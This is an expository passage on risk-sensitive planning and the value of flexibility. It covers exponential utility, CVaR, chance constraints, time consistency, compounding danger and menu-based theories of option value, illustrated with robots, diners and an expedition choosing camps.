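The property simplifies planning for Koenig's delivery robot, which must visit three offices in turn and may find a door closed on each leg. With an arbitrary utility, the planner has to consider all eight combinations of open and closed doors, and with 20 legs there would be over a million. With an exponential utility, it can work on each leg separately. In one of Koenig's examples, a leg takes 120 seconds half the time and 576 seconds otherwise. If θ is 0.01 per second (a value chosen here for illustration), the leg has a certainty equivalent of 508 seconds, and the robot should prefer any detour that is sure to take less.

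θ is hard to choose. As θ approaches 0, the agent minimises average cost, and as θ grows, it comes to care only about the worst possible outcome. In the choice between A and B, it switches to B once θ falls below about 0.0011. The right value also depends on the size of the costs. If every cost doubles, A's certainty equivalent rises from 10 to 20, but B's rises from 48 to 353. An agent with a θ suited to small purchases can therefore be far too cautious about large ones.

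### Looking at the worst cases

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst fraction α of cases. For α = 5%, B's worst cases are the 1% that cost 405 and another 4% that cost 5, so its CVaR is (0.01 × 405 + 0.04 × 5)/0.05 = 85. A always costs 10, so its CVaR is 10.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that makes this measure practical:

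CVaR_α = the smallest value of z + E[max(C − z, 0)]/α over all thresholds z

For B, the best threshold is z = 5, and the formula gives 5 + 0.01 × 400/0.05 = 85 again. The planner can search for the best threshold and the best action at the same time. With a list of possible scenarios, the calculation often reduces to a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even when it is large.

Rockafellar and Uryasev offered CVaR as an improvement on *value at risk*, the cost that the agent has a given probability of not exceeding. B costs no more than 5 in 95% of cases, so its value at risk at that level is 5, and it looks better than A. Because the disaster's probability is below 5%, this figure would be the same whether the disaster cost 405 or 405 million.

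One advantage of ignoring the far tail is that small errors in the probabilities of extreme losses matter less. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, prove that a tiny error in the probabilities can change CVaR, and a broad class of similar measures, by any amount. If an analyst adds to B a one-in-10,000 chance of costing a further million, the average of the worst 5% rises by about 2,000, while the value at risk stays at 5. This sensitivity is the reason for an agent that worries about disaster to use CVaR, and Shapiro and Li acknowledge that some authors make this argument. But it also means the answer can depend almost entirely on a guess about something nobody has observed.

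CVaR has the opposite weakness. An agent that considers only its worst 5% of outcomes gives no credit for savings in the other 95%. *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making Under Risk* (Mirzanejad, Bourdache and Mouaddib, 2026) therefore also considers measures that use every outcome but give more weight to the bad ones. One version squares the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome. For B, this lowers the weight of the ordinary cost from 0.99 to about 0.98 and raises the weight of the disaster from 0.01 to about 0.02. B then scores about 13, which is still worse than A but far below 85.

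Some evidence suggests that people attend to their worst cases. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, reanalysed the choices of 792 people in a game where each round had two decisions and an uncertain reward. A model based on averages fitted the majority better, but a model based on CVaR was the better fit for 40% of them, after a correction for its extra parameters. Many of that 40% seemed to focus on the worst fifth of outcomes or an even smaller share.

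If α is close to 0, the agent considers only the worst outcome, however unlikely, and would pay 400 to avoid B even if the disaster had a one-in-a-billion probability. It resembles an agent that never gets into a car for fear of an accident, even though staying at home also carries risks, such as a house fire. With α = 0.05 and the same one-in-a-billion disaster, the CVaR of B is just over 5, and the agent chooses B. An agent using CVaR would therefore refuse to leave the house only if the planner set α extremely low.

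### Limiting the chance of disaster

The agent can also treat safety as a condition to meet rather than a cost to add up. A *chance constraint* sets a maximum probability δ for the disaster:

minimise E[C], subject to P(C > 100) ≤ δ

When δ is 2%, both actions are allowed, and the agent takes B because its average cost is lower. If δ is reduced to 0.5%, the agent can no longer simply take B.

The general theory covers *constrained Markov decision processes*, in which an agent minimises one cost while keeping others within limits. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) gives a unified treatment. A chance constraint fits this theory if the planner counts each disaster as one unit of a second cost. If a disaster can happen at most once in a run, the expected total of this cost is the probability of disaster.

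Under a limit, the best policy may involve chance. With δ at 0.5%, the agent can toss a coin and take A on heads and B on tails. This has a 0.5% chance of disaster and an average cost of 9.5, which is better than always taking A. Little randomness is needed. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that an agent with K limits on long-run average costs never needs to randomise in more than K positions.

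A limit on danger also implies a penalty for disaster. B saves 1 on average but adds one percentage point of danger, so the two actions tie if the agent adds a penalty of 100 to the cost of a disaster. An agent that tosses the coin acts as if it used that penalty. Some planners prefer to set a limit because they don't want to put a number on a death, but the limit they choose still implies one.

The main objection to a limit is that it doesn't depend on how bad the disaster is. B passes the 2% test whether the disaster costs 405 or 40,005. If the average includes the disaster, the agent will still avoid B when the disaster costs 40,005, because B then costs 405 on average. But a planner who set a limit because the disaster's cost was hard to estimate may have left the disaster out of the average. B then counts as costing 5, and the agent takes it however bad the disaster is. The agent also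 has no reason to reduce the danger below the limit.

One reply is to set several probability limits, such as 2% for costs above 100 and 0.01% for costs above 10,000. Another is to limit CVaR instead. B's CVaR, the average cost of its worst 5% of outcomes, is 85 with the smaller disaster and 8,005 with the larger one, so this limit takes severity into account.

### When an agent abandons its own plan

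Another problem appears when the agent makes several decisions in a row. Gagne and Dayan give an example with gains instead of costs. The agent tries to maximize its average result in the worst 10% of cases. With probability 0.9, it receives 2 and is finished. Otherwise it must choose between a certain 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

At the start, the agent plans to gamble if it reaches the second choice. The worst 10% of cases are exactly those in which it does, and gambling gives it an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 in those cases, which is better than 0. But if it reaches the second choice, it looks at the worst 10% of what can happen from there, where the gamble always loses 2. The agent now takes the 0 and abandons its plan, although it has learned nothing that the plan hadn't allowed for.

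Researchers call this *time inconsistency*. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) formally defines the consistent case. If two plans have the same cost now, and the agent will judge the first no riskier than the second from the next stage on, then a time-consistent agent must also judge the first no riskier today. CVaR violates this condition when the agent recalculates it at each stage with the same α.

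Limits on the chance of disaster have the same problem. Suppose an agent accepts at most a 1% chance of disaster and has a 10% chance of reaching a dangerous crossing. An easy way over the crossing brings disaster 8% of the time. At the start, planning to use it adds only 0.1 × 8% = 0.8% to the chance of disaster, so the agent does. If the agent reaches the crossing, the chance of disaster is 8%, and the plan breaks the limit.

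Inconsistency can be expensive because the agent prepares for actions it won't take. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equal Risk Pricing and Hedging* (2021) gives an example in which the seller of a financial option sets aside money to cover its possible losses. If the seller plans with a single CVaR calculation at the start, it underestimates the money it needs by 6%.

The agent can avoid this by committing to its first judgement and adjusting the measure as it goes. In Gagne and Dayan's example, the runs that reach the second choice are the worst 10%, so on arrival the agent should raise α from 0.1 to 1 and compare plain averages. It then gambles as planned. At the crossing, the agent should raise its limit from 1% to 10%, because only one run in ten gets there. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) gives this answer to an older example by Haviv, in which the best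 policy stopped being the best partway through. The rest of the policy is still the best under a suitably changed limit, and the paper argues that Bellman's principle requires only this.

However, two agents that commit to their plans can face the same actions and dangers and still choose differently because one of them had better chances earlier. Good outcomes that can no longer happen still affect its choice. An agent that finds this unreasonable can *nest* its judgements instead. It works backwards from the last stage, as in the Bellman equation, and at each stage takes the CVaR of the values it has already calculated. It then knows from the start that it will refuse the gamble, so it has no plan to abandon.

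Nesting can make an agent far too cautious, because it takes the worst cases of values that already describe worst cases. In a variant of the example, Gagne and Dayan's nested agent accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

No adjustment of CVaR avoids this choice entirely. Shapiro and Li cite a result about *coherent* risk measures, which include CVaR. One requirement for coherence is that doubling every cost doubles the risk. If a coherent measure depends only on the probabilities of the costs, applying it stage by stage is equivalent to applying it once at the start only when the measure is the average or the worst case. This restriction does not apply to exponential utility, because doubling every cost does not double its certainty equivalent.

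Even exponential utility becomes inconsistent when the agent discounts later costs. A cost t steps later is multiplied by γᵗ, which has the same effect as multiplying θ by γᵗ. With γ = 0.95 and θ = 0.01, the effective θ is below 0.001 after 45 steps. An agent planning that far ahead would therefore choose B for that step, but if it recalculates when it gets there, it will choose A. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this criterion with Porteus's 1975 criterion, which keeps θ the same at every stage. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) presents methods for learning a policy from experience and proves that the result is optimal among policies that use one rule at every step. A single rule can't reproduce risk aversion that fades with time, so a policy that changes from step to step might still do better.

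Mirzanejad and colleagues defend commitment. If people care about how the whole run turns out, they argue, a nested measure changes the question to make it easier to compute. Their example compares two plans:

| Plan | Likely result | Disaster | Average | Average of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With protection | 20 (99%) | −110 (1%) | 18.7 | 7 |
| Without protection | 40 (90%) | −100 (10%) | 26 | −100 |

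Going without protection scores better on average, and paying for it scores better on CVaR. The ERQDP method searches for the policy that scores best when judged from the start, without listing every possible run. It plans with a simplified summary of the results, calculates the true score of the policy it finds, and then refines the summary. It also reports how far that policy could be from the best one.

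Shapiro and Li show that for almost any policy that no other policy beats in every case, one can construct later risk measures that make it time-consistent. This makes time consistency a weaker test of a good policy, since nearly any sensible policy can pass it. But the measures depend on the policy, so an agent can't use them to choose a policy.

### How small dangers compound

If an agent faces a separate chance p of a fatal accident at each of n steps, it survives them all with probability

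(1 − p)ⁿ

A limit on danger that looks strict for one action can be very loose for a whole run. If each step carries a 1% chance of fatal failure, the agent has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps. At 0.1% per step, its chance of surviving 100 steps is 90%. To keep the total danger over 100 steps below 1%, the agent must keep the danger of each step to about 0.01%.

The formula assumes that the dangers are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that a bridge is too weak to hold a truck, and otherwise it is sound. A driver who crosses once without trouble can cross another 99 times safely, so the total danger of 100 crossings is still 1%. To tell whether small dangers will add up, an agent needs to know whether each step brings a new danger or repeats an old one.

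Nesting exaggerates the effect. In *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) consider an agent that must survive several steps to receive a reward of 1, with a 5% chance of dying at each. Over three steps, its average reward is 0.95³ ≈ 0.86. With nesting, the agent considers only the worst 10% of cases at every step. Deaths make up half of those cases, so it acts as if each step carried a 50% chance of death and values the journey at 0.5³ ≈ 0.13.

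The agent that commits at the start instead becomes more cautious as it survives. Suppose it begins by considering the worst 30% of cases. The runs that die at the first step make up five of those 30 percentage points, so if it survives, it should consider the worst 25/95 ≈ 26% of the remaining cases, and the worst 22% after surviving another step. Gagne and Dayan found the same pattern in a simulated world with a pit of lava between the agent and its goal. The committed agent passed fairly close to the pit at first and kept further away towards the end, while the nested agent made a long detour from the beginning.

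### What a fatal loss costs

A fatal accident or a wrecked machine deprives the agent of everything it could still have gained. This loss equals the continuation value V of the position the agent would otherwise have reached, so an action that kills the agent with probability p has a danger of p × V.

Suppose B costs 5 and has a 1% chance of ending the run, and A costs 10 and is safe. The agent should take B if

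0.01 × V < 5

that is, if V is below 500. An agent with 400 still to gain takes the risk, and one with 600 doesn't, even though both maximise a plain average and neither is risk-averse. An agent at its last step has nothing further to lose and always takes B. Bellman's miner followed the same reasoning when he started in the poorer but safer mine.

Later dangers lower V, so an agent has more reason to be careful now if its future is safer. An agent that gains 10 at every step and then has a 1% chance of dying can expect to gain 1,000 in all. With a 5% chance, it can expect only 200. The first agent should give up the extra 5 for safety, but the second should not, because it will probably die soon anyway.

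The agent also has more to lose if it has many useful options. A machine that can move to other mines keeps its value after one mine is empty, so a 1% chance of wrecking it is a larger danger than the same chance of wrecking a machine that can work in only that mine. However, the ability to recover from lesser accidents can make other risks less serious.

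## What makes one position more versatile than another?

A mining machine that can move between mines is more versatile than one fixed in place, because it can do everything the fixed machine can and more. The safest test of versatility is that one position is at least as versatile as another if the agent can reach from the first everything it can reach from the second. Mathematicians call this ordering by *inclusion*. The expedition's junction camp passes this test when compared with the specialised camp, because it gives access to site 1 and two other sites.

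The test is safe because it doesn't depend on what the agent will want. If costs are equal, the best option within reach of the specialised camp is also within reach of the junction, whichever option that is. But if only the specialised camp had a path to a fourth site, neither camp would pass the test, because the better choice would depend on whether anyone needed the expedition at site 4.

When there are many sites, most pairs of positions can't be ranked by inclusion, which places one camp above another only if it has all the same sites within reach and at least one more. With three sites, a camp can have seven different sets of sites within reach, and inclusion ranks 12 of the 21 pairs of sets. With ten sites, it ranks only about 11% of pairs.

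### Counting the cost of switching

Inclusion also doesn't account for the cost of switching positions. A homeowner can sell her house for cash, and someone with cash can buy a house, so by inclusion the two positions are equally versatile. Jones and Ostroy refined the test to include switching costs. Under their definition, one position is more flexible than another if, whatever the agent is willing to spend on switching, it can reach from the first everything it could reach from the second.

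Suppose switching between three assets has the following costs:

| From | To cash | To bonds | To a house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Bonds | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| House | 6 | 7 | 0 |

An owner willing to spend 3 can move from cash into either of the other assets, from bonds only into cash, and from the house into neither. Repeating the comparison for every other sum ranks cash as more flexible than bonds, and bonds as more flexible than the house. The comparison has to leave out keeping the same asset, which is always free. Otherwise, the house would always give its owner an option that the other assets don't, having a house at no cost.

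Jones and Ostroy's two extremes are the perfectly flexible position, from which the agent can move to any other position at no cost, and the irreversible position, which it can't leave however much it pays. Holding cash is close to perfectly flexible, while a landowner who has cut down an ancient forest is in an irreversible position.

A more flexible position isn't necessarily better. Cash is more flexible than a house or bonds, but a house is somewhere to live and bonds pay interest. Many pairs of positions also can't be ranked by flexibility. Suppose site 1 is half a day from the specialised camp, while all three sites are a day from the junction. If the expedition can spare only half a day, it can reach one site from the specialised camp and none from the junction. If it can spare a whole day, it can reach more sites from the junction. To choose between the camps, it needs some idea of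 where it will have to go.

### Choosing a menu before knowing what one will want

An agent's choices can show what it thinks makes a position versatile, even if it never says so. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers an agent who first chooses a set of items and later picks one item from it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, illustrate this with a person who must choose now the menu for a dinner several months away. The menu corresponds to a position, and the dishes on it are the options that the position leaves open.

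Kreps assumed that the agent's ranking of menus obeys three axioms. First, she can compare any two menus, and her comparisons are consistent, so if she prefers the first menu to the second and the second to the third, she prefers the first to the third. Second, she likes a menu at least as much as any shorter menu it contains, which rules out menus that harm her by tempting her. Third, if adding some dishes to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them to a longer version of that menu doesn't improve it either. For example, if adding fish doesn't improve a menu of salad and steak, it doesn't improve a menu of salad, steak and soup.

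Kreps proved that an agent obeys these axioms exactly when she ranks menus as if she gave each menu x the value

V(x) = Σ max U(b, s)

where the sum is over possible future tastes s, U(b, s) is how much she would value item b if she had taste s, and the maximum is over the items b on the menu. She acts as if she will learn her taste before she orders and then pick the best dish for it. A taste can be any circumstance that affects what the items are worth. For the expedition, it would be the site where someone needs help.

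In the following example, the diner will feel like either a light meal or a heavy one:

| Menu | Light taste | Heavy taste | Value of menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Steak only | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Salad and steak | 6 | 8 | 14 |

The diner strictly prefers the menu with both dishes to either dish alone. She would not if she were certain of her taste. If she knew she would have the heavy taste, for example, she would value the menu with both dishes at 8, the same as steak alone. Kreps concluded that an agent who prefers a menu of two items to each item alone must be acting as if she were unsure what she will want.

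The formula also shows why his third axiom is reasonable. If fish adds nothing to a menu, then for every taste, some dish already there is at least as good. Those dishes are still there if more are added to the menu, so fish can't improve the longer menu either.

### What choices reveal about future tastes

In the example, adding salad to a menu with only steak is worth 4 points. The diner might expect to want a light meal half the time and value salad 8 points above steak when she does. Or she might expect to want one only a tenth of the time and value salad 40 points above steak when she does. Both give 4 points on average, so an observer who sees only her choice of menus can't tell how often she expects to want a light meal or how much she would then prefer salad.

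The tastes themselves can be just as hard to identify. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, an agent choosing among menus drawn from three items always prefers the longer menu. Two sets of tastes explain this equally well. The numbers below give the value of each item under the first, second and third taste in each set.

| Item | First set of tastes | Second set of tastes |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
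| b | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| c | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

With the first set, a single item is worth 4, any pair is worth 5 and all three are worth 6. With the second set, the values are 3, 5 and 6. Both sets rank the menus the same way, but they have no taste in common, because every taste in the first set has a tie between two items and no taste in the second set does.

Dekel and colleagues solved this by including lotteries in the menus. Suppose the agent can have item a or a coin toss between b and c. With the first set of tastes, this menu is worth 5, and adding a coin toss between a and b leaves it at 5. With the second set, the menu is worth 4.5, and adding the same toss raises it to 5. The added toss helps under the second taste in that set, where it is worth 1.5 on average and the other two choices are each worth 1. An observer can now tell which set of tastes the agent has by whether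 she values the extra lottery.

They prove that the set of future tastes is essentially unique if the agent will judge lotteries by expected utility once she knows her taste. The main requirement is that, when choosing a menu, she doesn't care whether she may toss a coin between its items. This is mild, because if she knows her taste, tossing a coin can't beat taking the best item. They admit that lotteries over dishes are artificial, but lotteries are natural for most positions, since later actions usually have uncertain results.

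In a 2007 corrigendum with Todd Sarver, Dekel and colleagues showed by example that the original axioms were too weak for two of their three versions of the result, and they gave stronger axioms. The correction changed the conditions under which such a set of tastes exists, but a set that exists is still unique.

Lotteries reveal the tastes but not how likely each one is. In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Ahn and Sarver (2013) identified these probabilities by also observing what the agent later picks from each menu. Their method requires two conditions. First, if adding an item makes a menu strictly better, the agent must sometimes choose that item. Second, if she sometimes chooses an added item for a reason other than breaking a tie, adding it must have made the menu better.

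Suppose the diner orders salad on 20% of evenings when both dishes are available. Salad adds 4 points averaged over all evenings, so on the evenings she orders it, she prefers it to steak by an average of 4/0.2 = 20 points. Steak adds 5 points to a menu with only salad, so on the other evenings she prefers steak by a smaller margin, averaging 5/0.8 = 6.25 points.

These figures assume that she expected to order salad on 20% of evenings. If she expected to order it half the time, the margin she had in mind was only 8. Ahn and Sarver's conditions can test whether she foresaw each taste she later had, but not whether she judged its probability correctly, because for any observed frequency some strengths of taste fit her choice of menu.

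### Can the agent simply count its options?

Counting options avoids having to know anything about future tastes. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three simple axioms lead to it:

- Any two menus with a single item offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- Adding a second item to a menu with one item increases freedom.
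- Adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Together with consistent comparisons, these axioms allow only one ranking, by number of items. Take two menus with two items each, {a, b} and {c, d}. The first axiom makes {a} equal to {c}, and adding b to both makes {a, b} equal to {c, b}. Likewise, {b} is equal to {d}, and adding c to both makes {c, b} equal to {c, d}. Therefore {a, b} is equal to {c, d}. For menus of different lengths, the second axiom makes {a, b} better than {a}, and adding c to both makes {a, b, c} better than {a, c}. The same steps work for longer menus.

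Pattanaik and Xu called the result naive. They were ranking freedom of choice, and by that measure a restaurant that serves only a diner's favourite dish is no better than one that serves only a dish she hates. An agent choosing a position, however, cares a great deal about how good its options are.

Counting options is sometimes right. The agent in Dekel and colleagues' example, who always prefers longer menus, obeys Kreps's axioms. In her first set of tastes, each item is the favourite under exactly one taste, by the same margin, and the other items are all equally poor substitutes for it. Counting works in this case, but it goes wrong when options are less evenly matched.

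A second copy of an item makes a menu longer but no more valuable. Ahn and Sarver point out that an agent with two identical items might choose between them at random, taking each half the time, even though she could lose either one and be no worse off. How often an agent uses an option is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds to the menu's value. If one copy were very slightly better than the other, she might choose it every time, and it would still add almost nothing.

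Duplicates do have value if one of them might become unavailable, which is why the monkey gained from having a second box. Suppose two paths lead to the same site and each is open on 90% of days. Having both raises the chance of getting through from 90% to 99% if they close independently, but the second path adds nothing if the same floods close both. Kreps's formula can cover this if "tastes" include the condition of the paths, with a flooded path worth nothing.

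An option adds nothing to a set of choices if it is never the best one. Suppose a restaurant offers soup, which a diner values at 5 when she wants a light meal and 7 when she wants a heavy one. These values add up to 12, more than the total for salad or steak alone. But if the menu already has both, adding soup doesn't improve it, because salad is a better light meal and steak is a better heavy one.

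An option's value therefore depends on which other options the agent has, so an agent that adds the best option one at a time can miss the best combination. If the diner can have only two dishes and starts with the best single dish, she picks soup. Adding either salad or steak then brings the total to 13, while salad and steak together are worth 14.

**Options the agent doesn't know of.** A path missing from the expedition's map adds to the number of paths on the ground, but the expedition can't choose it without finding it. If the expedition has a 10% chance of finding the path in time, whatever the circumstances, the path is worth a tenth of what it would be worth if it were on the map.

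A different problem arises when the agent knows of an option but doesn't foresee a use for it. Ahn and Sarver show how an observer could detect this. If a diner places no value on having salad on the menu but later orders it, and not just to break a tie, she has overlooked a taste. The observer can learn from her orders how often the taste occurs, but not how much she gains from satisfying it, because she didn't consider it when choosing a menu. The test is also hard to run because a diner who discovers a new taste will probably choose her next menu differently.

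An agent who knows that her list of possible events is incomplete may still want spare options. Dekel and colleagues intended their model partly for such an agent. She can't name everything that might happen, but she acts as if she had a complete view of how well each option might serve her. They leave open whether she really has this view.

### Counting differences instead

One could deal with near-duplicates by counting only options that differ from one another. Nehring and Puppe's *Diversity* reviews several ways to do this. In a later paper, Pattanaik and Xu sort the options into groups whose members are all similar to one another, and count the smallest number of groups needed. Two kinds of salad then count as one option. But this method treats any two options as either similar or not, so it may treat steak as being as different from salad as it is from a theatre ticket.

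The economist Martin Weitzman used numerical distances. In his basic formula, each new item adds its distance from the nearest item already in the set. The total can therefore depend on the order in which one adds the items. Suppose three towns lie along a road, with one mile between neighbours. Starting from one end, adding the middle town and then the far one gives 1 + 1 = 2, while adding the far town first gives 2 + 1 = 3. The total is the same for every order only if the two largest distances among any three items are equal, as they can be in a family tree of species.

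Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, instead add up the attributes that the items have. Each attribute has a weight and counts once, however many items have it:

v(S) = Σ λ_A, over all attributes A that at least one item in S has

where λ_A is the weight of attribute A. In their example, whales and rhinos are both mammals, while sharks are fish. Suppose being a mammal has a weight of 2, the features unique to whales and to rhinos have weights of 3 each, and those unique to sharks have a weight of 5. Every species is then worth 5 on its own. A whale and a shark together are worth 10, but a whale and a rhino are worth only 8, because they share the 2 points for being mammals. Counting species would make the two pairs equal.

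In this approach, an item never adds more to a set than to a subset of it, because the larger set may already have some of the item's attributes. Adding a rhino to a set containing just a shark adds 5 points, but adding it to a set containing a shark and a whale adds 3.

Choosing the weights is difficult because ten items form 1,023 groups that might share an attribute. Comparing one item with another would be easier, since there are only 90 such comparisons, but Nehring and Puppe show that diversity cannot always be calculated from how much each item differs from each of the others.

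Suppose two sets each contain three tools, and each tool can do two jobs. In the first set, one tool does jobs 1 and 2, another does jobs 2 and 3, and the last does jobs 1 and 3. In the second set, all three tools do job 1, and each also does one job that the others can't. Any two tools in the same set share exactly one job, so comparing tools in pairs gives the same result for both sets. But the first set covers three jobs and the second covers four, because any two tools in the first set can already do all three of its jobs and the third adds no new job.

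Measuring diversity avoids counting duplicates as extra options, but some differences aren't useful. A menu of salad and gravel is more diverse than one of salad and steak. If the weights reflect only how items differ, an agent that follows them will give up other benefits for variety it can't use.

The remedy is to base each weight on how likely the agent is to need that attribute and how much it would then gain. The diversity formula then becomes a special case of Kreps's formula, where each attribute corresponds to a future taste under which every item with the attribute is worth λ_A and every other item is worth nothing. Counting options is a narrower case, where each item has exactly one attribute, no two items share an attribute, and all the weights are equal.

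### What an extra option adds

When the probabilities are known, Kreps's formula gives the value of adding an option o to a menu M:

gain = Σ p(s) · max[0, u(o, s) − best(M, s)]

where p(s) is the probability of circumstances s, u(o, s) is the value of the new option in those circumstances after the cost of switching to it, and best(M, s) is the value of the best option the agent already has. The new option adds nothing in circumstances where an existing one is at least as good. Its total value is the chance that it proves best, multiplied by the average margin by which it does.

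An option that the agent almost never uses can be worth more than one it uses every day. If a ship needs its lifeboat on one voyage in 1,000 and the lifeboat then saves 10,000 points, the lifeboat is worth 10 points per voyage. If the crew prefers a second brand of coffee half the time, by 1 point, having that brand aboard is worth half a point.

An action may also lead to different menus depending on chance. Nehring (1999), in *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework*, extended the theory to this case with an axiom that favours "more opportunities in expectation". Under this axiom, an agent should like one action at least as much as another if, for every group of options, the first is at least as likely to make at least one option in that group available.

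For example, suppose one route leaves the expedition able to reach only site 1 half the time and only site 2 the other half. Another route leaves it able to reach both sites half the time and neither the other half. Both routes leave one site within reach on average and give a 50% chance of being able to reach any particular site. But the first route always leaves a site within reach, while the second leaves none half the time. When both sites are within reach, the expedition can still use only the better one. So if reaching a site is never worse than reaching none, the first route is at least as good wherever the expedition turns out to be needed, and strictly better if either site would do.

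## Why do more options gain value when outcomes further ahead are uncertain?

As an agent looks further ahead, an extra option tends to have a greater chance of proving best and a larger advantage if it does, because more can happen in the meantime to change which option is best. But the agent gains from this only if it can choose after learning what has happened.

### Choosing after learning

The diner in the earlier example values salad at 6 and steak at 2 when she wants a light meal, and salad at 3 and steak at 8 when she wants a heavy one. In this example, the two tastes are equally likely. If she has to order a week ahead, she should choose steak, which is worth 5 on average, while salad is worth 4.5. If she can order on the evening of the meal, when she knows which kind she wants, she gets salad worth 6 half the time and steak worth 8 the other half, an average of 7. Ordering later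 adds 2 points, although neither dish has become better.

If delay costs nothing, learning before choosing can never lower the average. Let X₁ to Xₙ be the uncertain values of n options. Then

E[max(X₁, …, Xₙ)] ≥ max(E[X₁], …, E[Xₙ])

The left side is the value the agent expects if it learns the options' values before choosing the best one, and the right side is the value it expects if it has to take the option with the highest average. In every possible case, the best option is worth at least as much as option 1, so the average value of the best option is at least as high as option 1's average. The same holds for every other option, including the one with the highest average. The two sides are equal only when one option is best, or tied for best, in every possible case, since the agent could then take that option whatever it learned.

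The size of the gain depends on how widely the values vary. Suppose all the options have the same average value, and their actual values are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s (the usual measure of spread). With two options, the better one is worth their average plus half the gap between them. The gap averages 2s/√π, so the gain is s/√π, or about 0.56s. For larger numbers of options, Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, give these figures:

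| Number of options | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from choosing after learning | 0 | 0.56s | 0.85s | 1.03s | 1.16s | 1.54s |

Doubling the spread doubles the gain, but doubling the number of options increases it by much less. The second option adds 0.56s, the third adds 0.29s and the tenth adds less than 0.1s.

Smith and Winkler calculated these numbers as a warning. In their example, all the options are equally good and only the agent's estimates of them vary. An agent that picks the option with the highest of ten estimates expects, on average, 1.54s more than it gets, because the highest estimate is usually one with a large upward error.

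Most agents are somewhere between these two cases. Suppose the true values of ten options have a spread of s, and the estimates contain errors with the same spread. The highest estimate will be about 2.18s above the average, but that option's true value will be only about 1.09s above it. With perfect estimates, the agent would have gained 1.54s. Errors therefore reduce the value of versatility even though they make it look larger. Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards what the agent believed before the analysis. Ben-Haim (2019) objects in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* that the agent may have no good source for the probabilities this correction requires.

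### How the gain grows with distance

Many uncertain quantities drift. Suppose the value of each option moves up or down by a random amount in every period, with a standard deviation of σ, and each movement is independent of the others. The variances of independent movements add up, so the variance after t periods is tσ² and the spread is its square root, σ√t. With two options, the gain is then

0.56 · σ · √t

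An agent that looks four times as far ahead can expect twice the gain. However, it also has to wait longer for it. With a discount factor of γ per period, the gain is worth 0.56 · σ · √t · γᵗ today. This is highest when t = 1/(2 ln(1/γ)), which is about 10 periods if γ is 0.95. With σ = 10, the figures are:

| Periods ahead | 1 | 4 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain at the time of choice | 5.6 | 11.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 39.9 |
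| Its present value | 5.4 | 9.2 | 10.7 | 7.8 | 3.1 |

A wider spread or more options would raise every figure in the bottom row without moving the peak. For a more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.99, the peak would come at about 50 periods.

How far ahead the outcomes are matters more when one option starts with a lead. If the first of the two options is better by 10 on average, the second adds value only when it turns out better than the first. The gain from having it is 2.0 after one period and 7.0 after four, so it more than triples. If the options were equal on average, it would only double.

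The square-root rule doesn't apply to quantities such as rainfall on a given day, which is hardly less predictable five years ahead than one year ahead. Once the spread has stopped growing, looking further ahead only lowers the present value of the gain. If the uncertainty is about a single event, such as an election, there is a gain only if the agent can choose after it.

### When the expedition should prefer the junction

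When the expedition was certain to go to site 1, the specialised camp was better by 90 to 75. Suppose now that site 1 is the right site today, but the expedition will set out only after t periods. In each period there is a 10% chance that events reshuffle the need, after which each of the three sites is equally likely. The chance of no reshuffle in t periods is 0.9ᵗ, and after a reshuffle site 1 is still right one time in three. The chance that site 1 is right when the expedition sets out is therefore

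p = 0.9ᵗ + (1 − 0.9ᵗ)/3 = 1/3 + (2/3) · 0.9ᵗ

The specialised camp is worth 90p. The junction is worth 75 whatever t is, as long as the expedition learns which site is right before it leaves camp. If it never learns, its best choice is site 1, which is always at least as likely to be right as the others, and the junction is worth only 80p − 5.

| Periods ahead | Chance that site 1 is right | Specialised camp | Junction, site known | Junction, site never known |
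|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90 | 75 | 75 |
| 1 | 93% | 84.0 | 75 | 69.7 |
| 2 | 87% | 78.6 | 75 | 64.9 |
| 3 | 82% | 73.7 | 75 | 60.5 |
| 5 | 73% | 65.4 | 75 | 53.2 |
| 10 | 57% | 50.9 | 75 | 40.3 |

If the expedition will learn the site, it should choose the specialised camp for t up to 2 and the junction from t = 3. The choice changes because the specialised camp has lost value by t = 3, not because the junction has gained any. The junction avoids the same loss because it has paths to sites 2 and 3.

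If the expedition never learns which site is right, the junction is a worse choice than the specialised camp at every distance. At t = 10, site 1 is wrong 43% of the time, and an expedition at the junction can reach both alternatives, but it has no reason to pick either. A team with no radio and no scouts should therefore choose the specialised camp, however uncertain the future is.

Between these extremes, the choice depends on the chance of learning, L. At t = 5, the junction is worth 53.2 without learning and 75 with it, so it beats the specialised camp if

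53.2 + 21.8 · L > 65.4

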